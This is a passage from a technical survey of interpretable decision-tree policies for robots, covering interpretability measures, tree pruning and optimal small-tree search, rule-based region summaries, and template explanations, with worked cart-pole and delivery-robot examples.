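They also examined which properties of a task predicted the best policies' scores. The number of features in the state accounted for 81 per cent of the predictive importance for running time and 36 per cent for program size. This suggests that robots with many sensors will tend to need policies that are harder to follow, though 16 tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

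The main weakness is that they validated the measures only by checking that the results resembled those of earlier human studies, rather than running a new one. The earlier studies had found trees easier to understand than models based on equations, but mostly concerned classification. Agreement about which type of model is easier also doesn't show that halving a tree's size in bytes makes it twice as easy to understand, or any easier at all. Even a short program can be unreadable. For example, the 22 numbers in the tiny network have no meaning on their own.

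Both measures also leave out repeated use over time. Kohler and colleagues note that an operator might have to read a policy repeatedly during a run, but they found that adding up the running time over whole episodes did not change their conclusions. For a person, the repetition would add considerable work. Following a 500-step cart-pole run by hand takes up to 1,000 comparisons even with the two-test tree, plus calculating where the pole goes after each push.

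### Can a tree be too short?

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, argue that a tree can be too small to be useful. They trained neural networks to be easier for small trees to imitate. For a network that separates poisonous from edible mushrooms, one of their trees tested only whether the mushroom had no odour. They considered this tree too simple to support meaningful conclusions about the network. They found a tree with an average path of 6.1 tests more useful because it showed which combinations of features led to each answer.

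The researchers judged this themselves after looking at the trees, and they recommend user studies. Their judgement also mixes up two possible shortcomings. If a short surrogate often disagrees with its network, it leaves out part of what the network does, and a longer tree could reveal it. But some of the mushroom trees from Schaaf and colleagues, with an average path of only 1.4 tests, had 100 per cent fidelity on the test data. A reader may learn little about mushrooms from such a tree, but a longer one could not match the network's answers on those examples any better.

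When the tree itself controls the robot, even a short tree describes the whole policy, as VIPER's one-test cart-pole tree does. A reader may still find that tree unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why such a simple rule keeps the pole up. A larger tree might look more informative, but it would be harder to check and wouldn't explain this any better, since the answer depends on the physics.

### Why a solver can go further than a person

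A computer can answer questions about a single decision for far larger trees than a person can. Even for DAGGER's 7,967-node Pong tree, a robustness calculation took at most 40 seconds. A solver doesn't need an overall impression of the policy, because it can check 4,879 boxes one at a time and discard each one once it passes.

A person who wants to understand a tree has to compare its rules. To check whether a robot ever speeds up as an obstacle gets closer, they have to find all the leaves for nearby obstacles, remember their actions and compare them with the actions for more distant obstacles. A tree with L leaves has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of leaves, which is 55 for the largest trees in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues and 73,920 for the Pong tree. Most pairs are irrelevant, but the reader has to work out which ones to ignore.

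The solver's advantage is less certain when a proof must cover many of the robot's steps, and the number of nodes is then a poor guide to how hard the proof is. A tree's size is therefore a better guide to whether a person can read it than to whether a program can prove it safe.

Engineers can use a program to search a large tree and then read only the leaves it finds, as Roth and colleagues did when they looked for leaves that made their robot freeze. This works if they know what to look for. In a small tree, they can also notice problems that nobody thought to search for. One Pong program in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* had only six tests, and one of them used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two are 99.9 per cent correlated in the normal game, so the problem didn't show in the score, but the policy did worse when the opponent stopped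 moving after returning the ball. Replacing the opponent's position with the ball's fixed this without retraining. The researchers already knew about this weakness from earlier work, so the example doesn't prove that a new reader would have spotted it, though with only six tests to check, they would have had a reasonable chance.

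## Can the tree be made smaller without changing what the robot does?

Some tests in a tree have no effect on the robot's actions, so a program can remove them safely. Beyond that point, making the tree smaller changes the policy, though the new policy may do the job almost as well. Engineers can cut back a finished tree, search for the best tree within a size limit, or use more complicated tests so that the tree needs fewer of them.

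### Cuts that change nothing

A test has no effect if both its branches end in the same action. CART can leave such tests in the tree. For example, it might separate states where the expert pushed left 95 per cent of the time from states where the expert pushed left 60 per cent of the time, and both leaves would push left. A program can replace the test with a single leaf, then check whether the test above has become unnecessary too. Ringer and Tokic call this subtree collapsing.

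A test also has no effect if an earlier test has settled its answer. Every state in leaf A of the cart-pole tree has an angle θ at or below -0.014. If the tree then tested whether θ ≤ 0.05, the answer would always be yes, and no state could reach the other branch.

These cuts don't change any action, so the score stays the same and all proofs still hold. But they don't always produce the smallest equivalent tree. For example, leaves A and B both push left, but collapsing can't merge them because they are under different tests. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) note in *dtControl 2+ε* that building the smallest tree is NP-complete, so practical tools rely on rules of thumb.

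Part of a tree may also cover states the robot never reaches. In an example from Kinská and colleagues, a robot on a hillside crosses a grid to reach a place that needs repair. It must avoid obstacles, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south instead. A tree that reproduces the best policy in every state has 33 nodes. Under that policy the robot never enters the column x = 0, so the tree doesn't need rules for it. Simplifications based on this and similar observations reduce the tree to 21 nodes without lowering the chance of success. The result holds only for the given starting point and model. If the robot were placed in that column, the smaller tree might choose different moves from the full one.

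### Cuts that change some actions

Ringer and Tokic distilled ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and tried three ways of cutting them further. One method removes everything below a certain depth and puts a leaf there with the most common action among the training examples. Another does the same wherever one action already dominates, which it measures with the Gini index:

impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

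Here pₖ is the share of examples with action k. If 95 of 100 examples at a node are pushes to the left and 5 are pushes to the right, the impurity is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.095. With a limit of 0.1, the node becomes a leaf that always pushes left, even if the five pushes to the right were the ones that kept the pole up.

The remaining method uses the robot's own behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count how often the robot visits each node.
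2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and collapse any redundant tests.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
4. If the reward is too low, put the batch back, halve it and try again with each half.
5. Stop when no further node can go without the reward falling too far.

The lowest acceptable reward in each round is

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), R_base − Δ)

where R_base is the original tree's reward, R_prev is the reward after the previous round, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one round and Φ is an absolute minimum. Suppose the original tree scores 500, Δ is 10 and Φ is 450. If the previous tree scored 480, the next one needs 470. If it scored 455, the next one needs 450.

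This method did best on most tasks. Reward usually fell slowly at first and then sharply once the tree was too small. In its last step on cart-pole, the method cut the tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, some of the steps were:

| Leaves | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 96 |
| 654 | 219 | 126 |
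| 126 | 164 | 150 |
| 116 | 138 | 164 |
| 32 | 206 | 91 |
| 29 | 185 | 131 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87 per cent of the reward with 3 per cent of the leaves. It also did much better than the 116-leaf tree. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit the training data too closely. But the rewards varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance. A few lucky runs could also lead the program to accept a cut that makes the tree worse.

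Kinská and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the loss from a model instead of estimating it from test runs. The engineer chooses a number ε, and the program returns a tree that satisfies

|V_tree(s₀) − V_best(s₀)| ≤ ε

where s₀ is the starting state and V is, for example, the probability of reaching the goal. With ε = 0.001, the hillside tree shrinks from 21 nodes to five. The robot goes up to the top edge, right to the next edge and then down. This is slightly riskier because the robot can slide back into an obstacle as it climbs, but it adds at most one failure per thousand missions on average.

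With ε = 0.01, nearly half of the benchmarks needed only a tree with a single node, which gives the same action in every state. This suggests many of the benchmarks are easy, so the result is weak evidence of how far trees for harder tasks could shrink. The method also needs a finite model with known probabilities.

### Rare states disappear first

Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. But the check can only detect problems that occur in the test runs. Suppose one leaf stops a robot when a person steps in front of it, which happens on average once in 100,000 decisions, or about every half hour at 50 decisions per second. A test of 100 runs with 500 decisions each has about a 60 per cent chance of never reaching that leaf. The program would then count no visits and remove the leaf early, and the runs used to check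 the reward would be just as likely not to include a person stepping in front of the robot.

A smaller tree can also fail during the test and still pass it. If one run in 100 ends immediately, the average reward falls by about 1 per cent, which is less than the 2 per cent drop per round allowed by the settings in the example above.

According to Kinská and colleagues, an older tool used simulation to learn only the decisions in frequently visited states, and some of its trees lost more performance than they were supposed to. Their own program therefore checks the finished tree against the model and leaves out the riskier cuts if necessary.

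How much it matters to lose rarely used branches depends on what the tree is for. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits trees to doctors' decisions and prunes branches that few patients would follow. That is reasonable for describing typical practice, but a robot controlled by a tree needs its emergency branches, even if it rarely uses them. An engineer could protect them by starting some of the test runs in dangerous states.

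### Searching for the best small tree

Pruning starts from the strategy the tree already follows, whereas a search can find a different strategy that suits a small tree better, such as staying in the safe lane on the pothole road. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two averages 13.3 steps because it avoids a staircase-shaped corner that would take many tests to describe.

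The optimisation problem is to choose the feature and threshold for each test, and the action for each leaf, that maximise expected return. This is harder than fitting a tree to a fixed dataset, because changing the action at one leaf also changes which states the robot visits next and the expected return from its other decisions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPAYNT, first computes the best policy without any size limit, which is comparatively easy for a finite model. If that policy fits into a tree of the permitted depth, the search ends. Otherwise, the program divides the possible policies into groups, such as those that first go up and those that first go right, and repeats the process for each. It discards a group if even the best policy in it, of any size, is no better than the best tree found so far.

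In one model with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22, and the tree lost less than 1 per cent of its performance. But Kinská and colleagues report that dtPAYNT ran out of time on most of their benchmarks.

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, divide the problem into rounds. In each round, their program calculates how much return the current tree earns from every state. It then holds these values fixed and looks for the tree T that maximises

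Σᵢ wᵢ · Q_old(i, T(i))

Here Q_old(i, a) is the return from taking action a in state i and following the old tree afterwards, and wᵢ is the weight of state i. With the values fixed, each state contributes a separate term, so the problem is again like fitting a dataset. Branch and bound then searches over the tests and leaf actions, discarding groups of trees that can't beat the best tree found so far.

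Given enough time, each round finds the best tree for its fixed values, but this tree may not be the best one for the task. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches the optimum only if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy, in which case the size limit does not reduce performance. In their main experiments, they stopped each round after five minutes and let the program change only about half of the tree's parameters at a time, so a round could fail to find the best tree for its fixed values.

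The largest problem had 7,958 states and 11 features. One round for a tree of depth three took 43 seconds on ten processor cores, while a standard solver had not finished after four hours. On a problem with 4,093 states, a round took 16 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the solver. But the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, since neither method could finish a round within four hours on a game with only 625 states, in which a tiger chases an antelope around a grid.

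Given an hour for the whole search, SPOT found better depth-three trees than OMDT, an earlier method by Vos and Verwer, on five of nine problems and worse ones on four. SPOT did better on some of the larger problems when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. Some of the reported percentage gains are large only because the scores are close to zero. One gain of 506 per cent is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

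SPOT needs a complete table of transition probabilities. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2025), in *In Search of Trees*, need only a simulator whose results contain no randomness. Their program, Broccoli, searches all trees up to a size limit, with thresholds from a fixed list. If n is the number of tests, P the number of possible tests and A the number of actions, a tree of a given shape can be filled in this many ways:

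Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹

For cart-pole with 20 thresholds per feature and two actions, there are 51,200 ways to assign tests and actions to a tree of a given shape with two tests, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ ways for a tree with seven.

Broccoli skips trees that would produce the same run as an earlier tree. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 wouldn't change any decision, so the program moves on to the next threshold above 2.3. For cart-pole trees of depth two and 100 starting states, this reduced the number of trees tried from 2.2 million to 88,000 and the time from 7.5 seconds to 1.3.

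Broccoli searches for trees within the size limit that use only the listed thresholds. It guarantees that none of them does better than the tree it returns in the worst case over the chosen starting states, and that no smaller one does equally well. It can also prove that no suitable tree exists. The guarantee doesn't cover other starting states, even ones between those chosen.

The largest searches, for trees of depth three, took an average of 287 seconds for cart-pole, 366 for a pendulum and 446 for the mountain car with 20 thresholds per feature. Cart-pole took longer with only ten thresholds, at 1,420 seconds, because using 20 sometimes let the program find a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum of 10,000 steps and stop early.

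All three tasks had few features and allowed only two actions. Van der Kuil's *Discretizing Continuous Action Spaces for Optimal Decision Trees* (2025) extended Broccoli to continuous forces by dividing them into fixed levels. By the formula above, doubling the number of levels multiplies the number of possible trees with three tests by 16.

### Letting each test do more

A tree can also shrink if its tests compare features with each other. Suppose a paddle and a ball can each be at heights 1 to 4, and the paddle should move up if the ball is higher and down otherwise:

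```
ball at 4     up     up     up     down
ball at 3     up     up     down   down
ball at 2     up     down   down   down
ball at 1     down   down   down   down

paddle at     1      2      3      4
```

The boundary between the actions is a staircase, and the smallest axis-aligned tree has six tests:

```
paddle ≤ 1 ?
├── yes: ball ≤ 1 ?   yes: down,  no: up
└── no:  paddle ≤ 2 ?
         ├── yes: ball ≤ 2 ?   yes: down,  no: up
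         └── no:  paddle ≤ 3 ?
                  ├── yes: ball ≤ 3 ?   yes: down,  no: up
                  └── no:  down
```

With 100 possible heights, it would have 198 tests. A single diagonal test, ball − paddle > 0, replaces them all.

In return, the reader has to subtract before comparing, which is easy for two heights on the same screen. The cart-pole rule that pushes left if wθ + ω is negative is harder to understand, because the reader has to make sense of a weighted sum of an angle and a speed. A test with ten features and ten weights does the same calculation as a neuron that is either on or off, and is about as hard to interpret.

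*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) lets the engineer decide how much extra complexity to accept. If the engineer gives tests on several features half the priority of tests on one, the program uses them only where they separate the actions at least twice as well.

INTERPRETER, the method that produced the Pong and Seaquest programs in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, splits only on single features and differences between two features. It adds every difference to the data as an extra feature, then runs CART. Seaquest's 172 features have 14,706 differences, and INTERPRETER ran out of memory. Removing the features that never change left 54 features, with 1,431 differences.

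With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the neural networks on six of eight Atari games. Without the differences, no tree came close to the networks' performance. On simulated robots, the trees matched the networks for half-cheetah and a swimming robot, but failed for Hopper and a two-legged walker. Ringer and Tokic used the same distillation method with up to 1,024 leaves and reached only 56 per cent of their network's reward on half-cheetah, so success on that robot may depend on the network or the settings.

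INTERPRETER then converts the tree into a Python program and merges branches where possible. The cart-pole tree would become:

```
if theta > -0.014 and omega > -0.201:
    return "right"
else:
    return "left"
```

This rewriting merges leaves A and B, which subtree collapsing could not do. It preserves every action if done correctly, but the paper's example contains a misprint. Both branches of the shortened Pong program return "UP", although one should leave the paddle where it is.

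People can edit the program directly. In Seaquest, adding one rule at the top to make the player bring divers to the surface raised the share of games in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. In a tennis game, two 32-node programs, one trained for each side of the net, with an added test to choose between them, did better than a single 64-node program.

Putting formulas in the leaves, as the driving trees do, also reduces the number of nodes. Suppose the right force on a cart is 100θ newtons, where the angle θ is between -0.1 and 0.1 radians. A tree with a fixed force in each leaf needs ten leaves to stay within one newton of the right force. A single leaf with the formula gives it exactly, but the reader then has to calculate the force.

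Tests supplied by an expert can shrink a tree even further. Ashok and colleagues studied a cruise control system that has to stay close to the car in front without hitting it. Another program had produced a table of about 300,000 lines listing the safe actions in every state. An axis-aligned tree for this table had 987 nodes, but a tree with tests based on the equations of motion had only 11. Its main tests use the formula for the distance after t seconds:

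d_new = d + (v_f − v_o)·t + ½(a_f − a_o)·t²

Here d is the current distance, and v and a are the speed and acceleration of the front car (f) and the controlled car (o). The root test checks whether the controlled car could accelerate for one step, then brake, and still keep its distance even if the front car brakes hard, which is the worst case. If so, accelerating is safe. Another test checks the same for holding the current speed, and the rest deal with the minimum and maximum speeds.

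The reader has to follow some physics, but each of the main tests now has a clear purpose. Ashok and colleagues found a bug in the original model this way. A person has to suggest the formula, and the software can then fit its unknown numbers.

Letting the program keep only one of the safe actions in each state also shrinks the tree to three nodes. With that tree, the car slows down until it reaches its minimum speed. It never hits the car in front, but the tree does nothing to keep it close. Choosing among permitted actions can also stop a robot from reaching its goal. If a robot may either wait or move on, a tree that always selects waiting will keep it there forever.

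### When does an old proof still apply?

A smaller tree that changes any actions generally needs a new proof, just as a hand-edited tree does, but comparing it with the old tree can sometimes make that proof unnecessary. For axis-aligned trees, a program can check each leaf of the old tree against each leaf of the new one and list the boxes where they overlap but choose different actions. Trees with 1,024 and 32 leaves have 32,768 such pairs, which a computer can check quickly. If none of the listed boxes overlaps the reachable set from the old proof, the robot never reaches a state where its action has changed, so the old proof still applies. An inspector can also use the list to see whether the changes affect any dangerous states.

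If a new proof is needed, diagonal tests can make it harder even if the tree is smaller, because a verifier that works with boxes can't split a box exactly along a diagonal.

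## Can a large tree be summarised one region at a time?

Engineers can leave a large tree in control of the robot and summarise it with a few rules for each situation people care about, such as "an obstacle is near" or "the battery is low". Unlike pruning, this doesn't change the policy. Such a sub-space summary is a surrogate, so it may describe the robot's behaviour wrongly. But if the policy is an axis-aligned tree and each rule is a set of limits on features, a program can list every box where the summary and the policy differ, as it can for two trees.

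### A summary of a small navigation tree

Suppose the tree below drives a delivery robot. "Distance" is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, and "battery" is the percentage of charge left. The numbers on the right show how many of 1,000 recorded decisions ended in each leaf.

```
battery ≤ 20 ?
├── yes: distance ≤ 0.5 ?
│        ├── yes: battery ≤ 5 ?
│        │        ├── yes: drive to charger     (leaf 1)     2
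│        │        └── no:  stop                 (leaf 2)     8
│        └── no:  drive to charger              (leaf 3)   150
└── no:  distance ≤ 0.5 ?
         ├── yes: stop                         (leaf 4)    90
         └── no:  distance ≤ 1.5 ?
                  ├── yes: drive slowly        (leaf 5)   200
                  └── no:  drive at full speed (leaf 6)   550
```

To find out what the robot does within half a metre of an obstacle, a reader has to look at leaves 1, 2 and 4, which are in different branches. Leaves 2 and 4 both stop the robot, and their boxes meet at a battery level of 20 per cent, so they merge into a single box. The rule "near an obstacle, the robot stops if the battery is above 5 per cent" describes that box exactly. The shorter rule "near an obstacle, the robot stops" is wrong for leaf 1, which covers 2 of the 100 decisions in this region.

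When the battery is low, leaves 1 and 3 both send the robot to the charger. Together they don't form a box, because leaf 2 takes up one corner, so an exact summary needs an exception. Without the exception, the rule is right for 152 of 160 decisions. The short version of the whole summary is:

| Situation | Rule | Decisions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle within 0.5 m | Stop | 100 | 98% |
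| Battery at 20% or below | Drive to charger | 160 | 95% |
| Neither | Drive slowly within 1.5 m of an obstacle, otherwise at full speed | 750 | 100% |

Researchers judge such summaries by four properties:

- Coverage is the share of decisions to which at least one rule applies. It is 100 per cent here, but would be 25 per cent without the last row.
- Fidelity within a region is the share of its decisions for which the rule gives the robot's real action.
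- Overlap counts the decisions to which more than one rule applies. Ten decisions involve both a near obstacle and a low battery, and the two rules contradict each other there.
- Length is the number of rules and conditions. The summary has four rules, and the tree has six.

If "stop" takes priority where the rules overlap, the summary is right for 998 of the 1,000 decisions. Both errors are in leaf 1, where the robot drives off with an obstacle less than half a metre away. An inspector would probably want to see that leaf first.

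### Two-level rule sets

In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues built MUSE, a program that searches for a summary that balances these properties well. They designed it for classifiers, such as a network that predicts from medical records whether a patient has depression. Each rule in the summary has three parts (q, s, c), where q describes a region, s is a condition within it and c is the answer. For the delivery robot, q could be "battery above 20 and distance above 0.5", s "distance at most 1.5" and c "drive slowly". If several rules apply, MUSE uses the one that most often matches the model's answer. If none applies, it gives the most common answer among the examples that no rule covers.

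The search maximises a weighted sum that rewards coverage and penalises disagreement with the model, overlap and the number of conditions. It also penalises rules that test the same feature in both q and s, to keep the regions distinct from the logic inside them. The experiments limited each summary to 20 rules and five regions. MUSE lets users limit which features can define the regions.

Finding the best summary is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the highest possible score. This guarantee is weak, because even an empty summary scores well by having no errors, no overlap and no length. The experiments used only groups of conditions that held for at least 1 per cent of the examples, so a situation as rare as leaf 1, with 0.2 per cent, could not have become its own region.

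*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), which describes a forerunner of MUSE, gives two reasons for this format. Nesting rules inside regions can make a summary more compact than a flat list with the same fidelity. Also, unlike the rules in an "if, else if" list, these rules have no order, so a reader can understand one without working through all those before it.

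Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the format on 33 people, who each saw one of three kinds of rules describing a depression network. Each person answered five questions, such as whether the rules guaranteed that a 65-year-old woman would count as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using regions that matched each question.

| Rules | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
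|---|---|---|
| MUSE, regions matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 |
| MUSE, same regions for every question | 94.5% | 160 |
| Unordered rules without regions | 89.2% | 231 |
| "If, else if" list | 83.7% | 369 |

With about 11 people in each group, the difference in accuracy between the two MUSE versions is about two answers. The difference in speed is much larger. But the researchers chose the matching regions themselves, whereas an inspector has to know which situation to ask about.

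As in the *ReShap* study, a correct answer showed only that people understood the summary, not the network. The summary can differ considerably from the network. MUSE's rules, with an average of ten conditions each, matched the network for only about 80 per cent of patients. *How do I fool you?* (2019) adapts MUSE to produce misleading explanations that manipulate users' trust.

### Asking when the robot does something

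A reader can also start from an action instead of a region. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built a visual tool called PolicyExplainer that fits a surrogate tree to a policy and lets users ask when the agent takes a given action. It answers in three steps:

1. Find all the leaves with that action.
2. Count the states in each leaf and keep the three largest leaves.
3. Turn each of their paths into a rule with one range per feature.

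In one demonstration, a simulated robot can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. A single decision shows it driving past the second box, but asking when it picks up boxes returns rules that require it to be empty-handed, which reveals the general pattern.

Keeping only three leaves makes the answer short but, like pruning, can hide rare exceptions. If the delivery robot's tree had three larger leaves that sent it to the charger, leaf 1 would disappear from the answer. PolicyExplainer shows how many states each rule covers, but listing the smallest leaves first might be better for an inspection.

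Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with a method that answers in text. All ten preferred the visual version, and some gave up on the text because it was so long. However, the students decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and the researchers did not check. The study is evidence that short visual answers are easier to read than long sentences, but it doesn't show that the students understood the policy.

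### Faults at the edges of regions

In the delivery robot's summary, the rule for near obstacles and the rule for a low battery both look reliable, with fidelities of 98 and 95 per cent. The fault is in the small area where their regions overlap, which contains ten decisions. "Stop" is right in eight of them and "drive to charger" in two. Fidelity averaged over a whole region doesn't show this, so a careful summary would report the fidelity of each overlap separately.

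Some researchers describe the boundaries between actions instead of the regions. SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao, does this for policies with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to more actions. Their version works as follows:

1. For each recorded state, calculate how much each feature contributed to the policy's choice. The calculation uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the features by averaging the effect of adding each one.
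2. Group these lists of contributions into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state whose contributions are about equally far from both centres.
4. Ask the original policy which action it takes in each of these boundary states.
5. Fit a decision tree or a simple formula to the answers.

Qian and Zhao added step 4 because, with many actions, a point between two clusters can be close to several others.

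The method produces only one boundary state for each pair of actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so the tree learns from just 36 examples with 16 features each. The boundary between two actions is usually a long surface, and one point gives little information about its shape. In the racing game RoadRunner, one tree agreed with its network in only 54.7 per cent of states, though it scored higher than the network. A formula for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. The 16 features are also unnamed, like those in *ReShap*.

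A policy that is already a tree doesn't need this estimation, because its boundaries are the thresholds between neighbouring leaves with different actions. For the delivery robot, a complete list of boundaries would include the line "near an obstacle, the robot changes from stopping to driving when the battery falls to 5 per cent", which exposes the fault in leaf 1. The list can be long, however, because a leaf can have many neighbours, and a large tree may have more boundaries than leaves.

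### Showing only the differences

*Incremental XAI* (2024) criticises region-by-region methods, including MUSE, for ignoring that people have to remember the explanations and relate them to each other. It proposes explaining the largest region in full and describing the smaller ones by how they differ from it.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested a related idea. A contrastive tree describes a policy π by comparing it with one that the reader already knows:

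explanation(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π_known(s), and "same as the known policy" otherwise

Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half, goes down in the upper half, and stays still if the way is blocked. Participants then used trees to predict the moves of another character. Some trees were complete, and others had leaves marked "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers analysed results from the 51 of 87 participants who passed the practice questions.

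| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Contrastive trees were never significantly better than complete trees, even when they had about half as many leaves. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind takes effort, although all but one participant remembered it when asked. They also think contrastive trees might do better against much larger complete trees. Most robot policies have far more than ten leaves, so the study doesn't show whether contrastive trees would be better for them.

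The usefulness of a contrastive tree also depends on the task. Predicting an action requires the complete policy, so a contrastive tree adds a step. An engineer who has just repaired a tree wants to know what changed, and a list of differences shows that directly. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Amitai and Amir in which people chose the better of two policies more successfully when they saw where the policies disagreed than when they saw a full summary of each.

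### Following the robot from one region to the next

Even with an exact summary of every region, a reader may not be able to predict what the robot will do over time. Suppose the delivery robot is driving to the charger with 15 per cent battery, and someone has left a crate in its path. Half a metre from the crate, leaf 2 stops the robot. The crate stays where it is, so the robot waits while its battery runs down. At 5 per cent, leaf 1 applies instead, and the robot drives on towards the crate. A reader who knew all six rules could still fail to foresee this, because the rules don't describe how the battery drains while the robot stands still.

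Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, add this kind of information to a surrogate tree. Besides grouping states by action, as CART does, TripleTree looks for groups with similar expected returns and similar changes from one step to the next. It scores each possible split by

θ₁ × (gain for actions) + θ₂ × (gain for returns) + θ₃ × (gain for changes)

where a gain is the reduction in variety within the groups, relative to the variety in the whole dataset, and the weights θ set the priorities. TripleTree then counts how the agent moves between leaves:

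P(L → L′) = visits to leaf L that end with a move to L′ / all visits to L

If the delivery robot stopped in leaf 2 fifty times and one of those stops ended in leaf 1, the probability of that move would be 0.02. An inspector would see from this that the robot can switch directly from stopping to driving on with an obstacle still in front of it.

Bewley and Lawry used TripleTree on a high-scoring neural network for Lunar Lander. They linked leaves into likely paths and found that the spacecraft took a wider route when it approached from the right. It sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground. It also tended to overshoot when it straightened up from a tilt to one side but not the other. The task is symmetric, so these are weaknesses in the policy that were not visible in its score.

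This tree had 450 leaves. Bewley and Lawry used 200 even for a toy road with two features and two actions, because TripleTree also splits states that share an action if their returns or changes differ. People therefore have to rely on plots of the tree, but with eight features, a plot of two of them averages over the other six. If a side engine fired left in half of the states behind one point and right in the other half, the plot would show it as off.

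The paths between leaves can also be misleading. The states that enter a leaf from one neighbour may not be the ones that leave it for another, so a path that looks likely may not match any real run. If no path connects two leaves, the robot never went from one to the other in the recording, but it might still be able to.

### One tree for each mode

Some robots need memory because their sensors can't distinguish between places that require different actions. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, divide a policy with memory into modes. Each mode has one small tree for choosing the action and another for determining when to switch modes. In their maze example, a mouse sees only the walls around it. At one kind of junction it goes left in the first mode and right in the second, which a single tree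 without memory could not represent.

The trees reproduce the original policy exactly. On one set of benchmarks, they were on average 1.7 times smaller than the tables of actions and 13.5 times smaller than the tables for switching. They can still be too large to read. One policy with five modes needed 19,551 nodes for its switching rules.

Azeem and colleagues also checked whether they could explain the policies to a colleague. In one task, a rover with limited fuel has to cross a slippery grid. They could easily read from the trees that the rover starts by moving south and later turns east, north and west. This description was correct and complete, but it did not give them an intuitive understanding of the behaviour. They had to work out for themselves that the rover kept circling back to its starting point to refuel until it safely reached a second fuel station. The trees did help, since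 the researchers could not get this insight from the original tables. But they judged this themselves and did not test other readers.

The maze study with Alice is another hint that following rules and grasping a strategy are different skills. Narayanan and colleagues at first also asked participants to describe the other character's general strategy in one or two sentences, but dropped the question because it seemed ill-defined even to people who predicted individual moves well.

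None of these studies tested its summaries on a physical robot. Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of defendants, students and patients, and the others used games, grid worlds and simulations. Real sensors would make the boundaries between regions less clear. If the delivery robot's distance reading flickered between 0.49 and 0.51 metres, the robot would keep switching between stopping and driving slowly, although the summary presents these as two separate situations.

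## Can a tree be turned into plain language without misleading the reader?

A region summary is still a list of rules, and many people who work with robots would find a sentence easier to understand. A program can turn any decision path into an accurate sentence by filling in a template, but a long path makes a long sentence. Language models write shorter and more natural explanations, partly by leaving things out and partly by adding things that the path doesn't contain, such as the robot's goal.

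### Filling in a template

A template is a sentence with gaps for the action and the conditions. The program fills it in three steps:

1. Trace the state from the root to its leaf and list every test with its answer.
2. For each feature, keep only the strictest lower limit and the strictest upper limit.
3. Put the remaining limits into words and insert them after "because".

In plain language, leaf B of the cart-pole tree becomes "The robot pushed left because the pole's angle was above -0.014 radians and its angular velocity was at or below -0.201 radians per second."

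The path to leaf 1 of the delivery robot's tree has three tests, but the battery test at 5 per cent makes the earlier one at 20 per cent redundant. The explanation therefore needs only two conditions: "The robot drove to the charger because the battery was at or below 5 per cent and an obstacle was within 0.5 metres."

Merging doesn't help when every test concerns a different feature. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, print a path with 32 conditions from a simulated rescue mission. An engineer who removes rubble and a medic who treats victims move through 20 rooms in a grid. The first number of a room increases towards the east and the second towards the south. No two conditions merge, so the best a template can do is to group them:

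```
The engineer moved east to room (1, 2) because
  rubble is in:          (2, 2), (3, 4)
  no rubble is in:       (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3),
                         (2, 4), (3, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3)
  no victim is in:       (0, 3), (2, 3)
  already explored:      (0, 3)
  the engineer isn't in: (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3),
                         (1, 4), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 0), (3, 1),
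                         (3, 2), (3, 3), (3, 4)
  the medic isn't in:    (1, 4), (2, 1), (2, 4), (3, 1), (3, 2)
```

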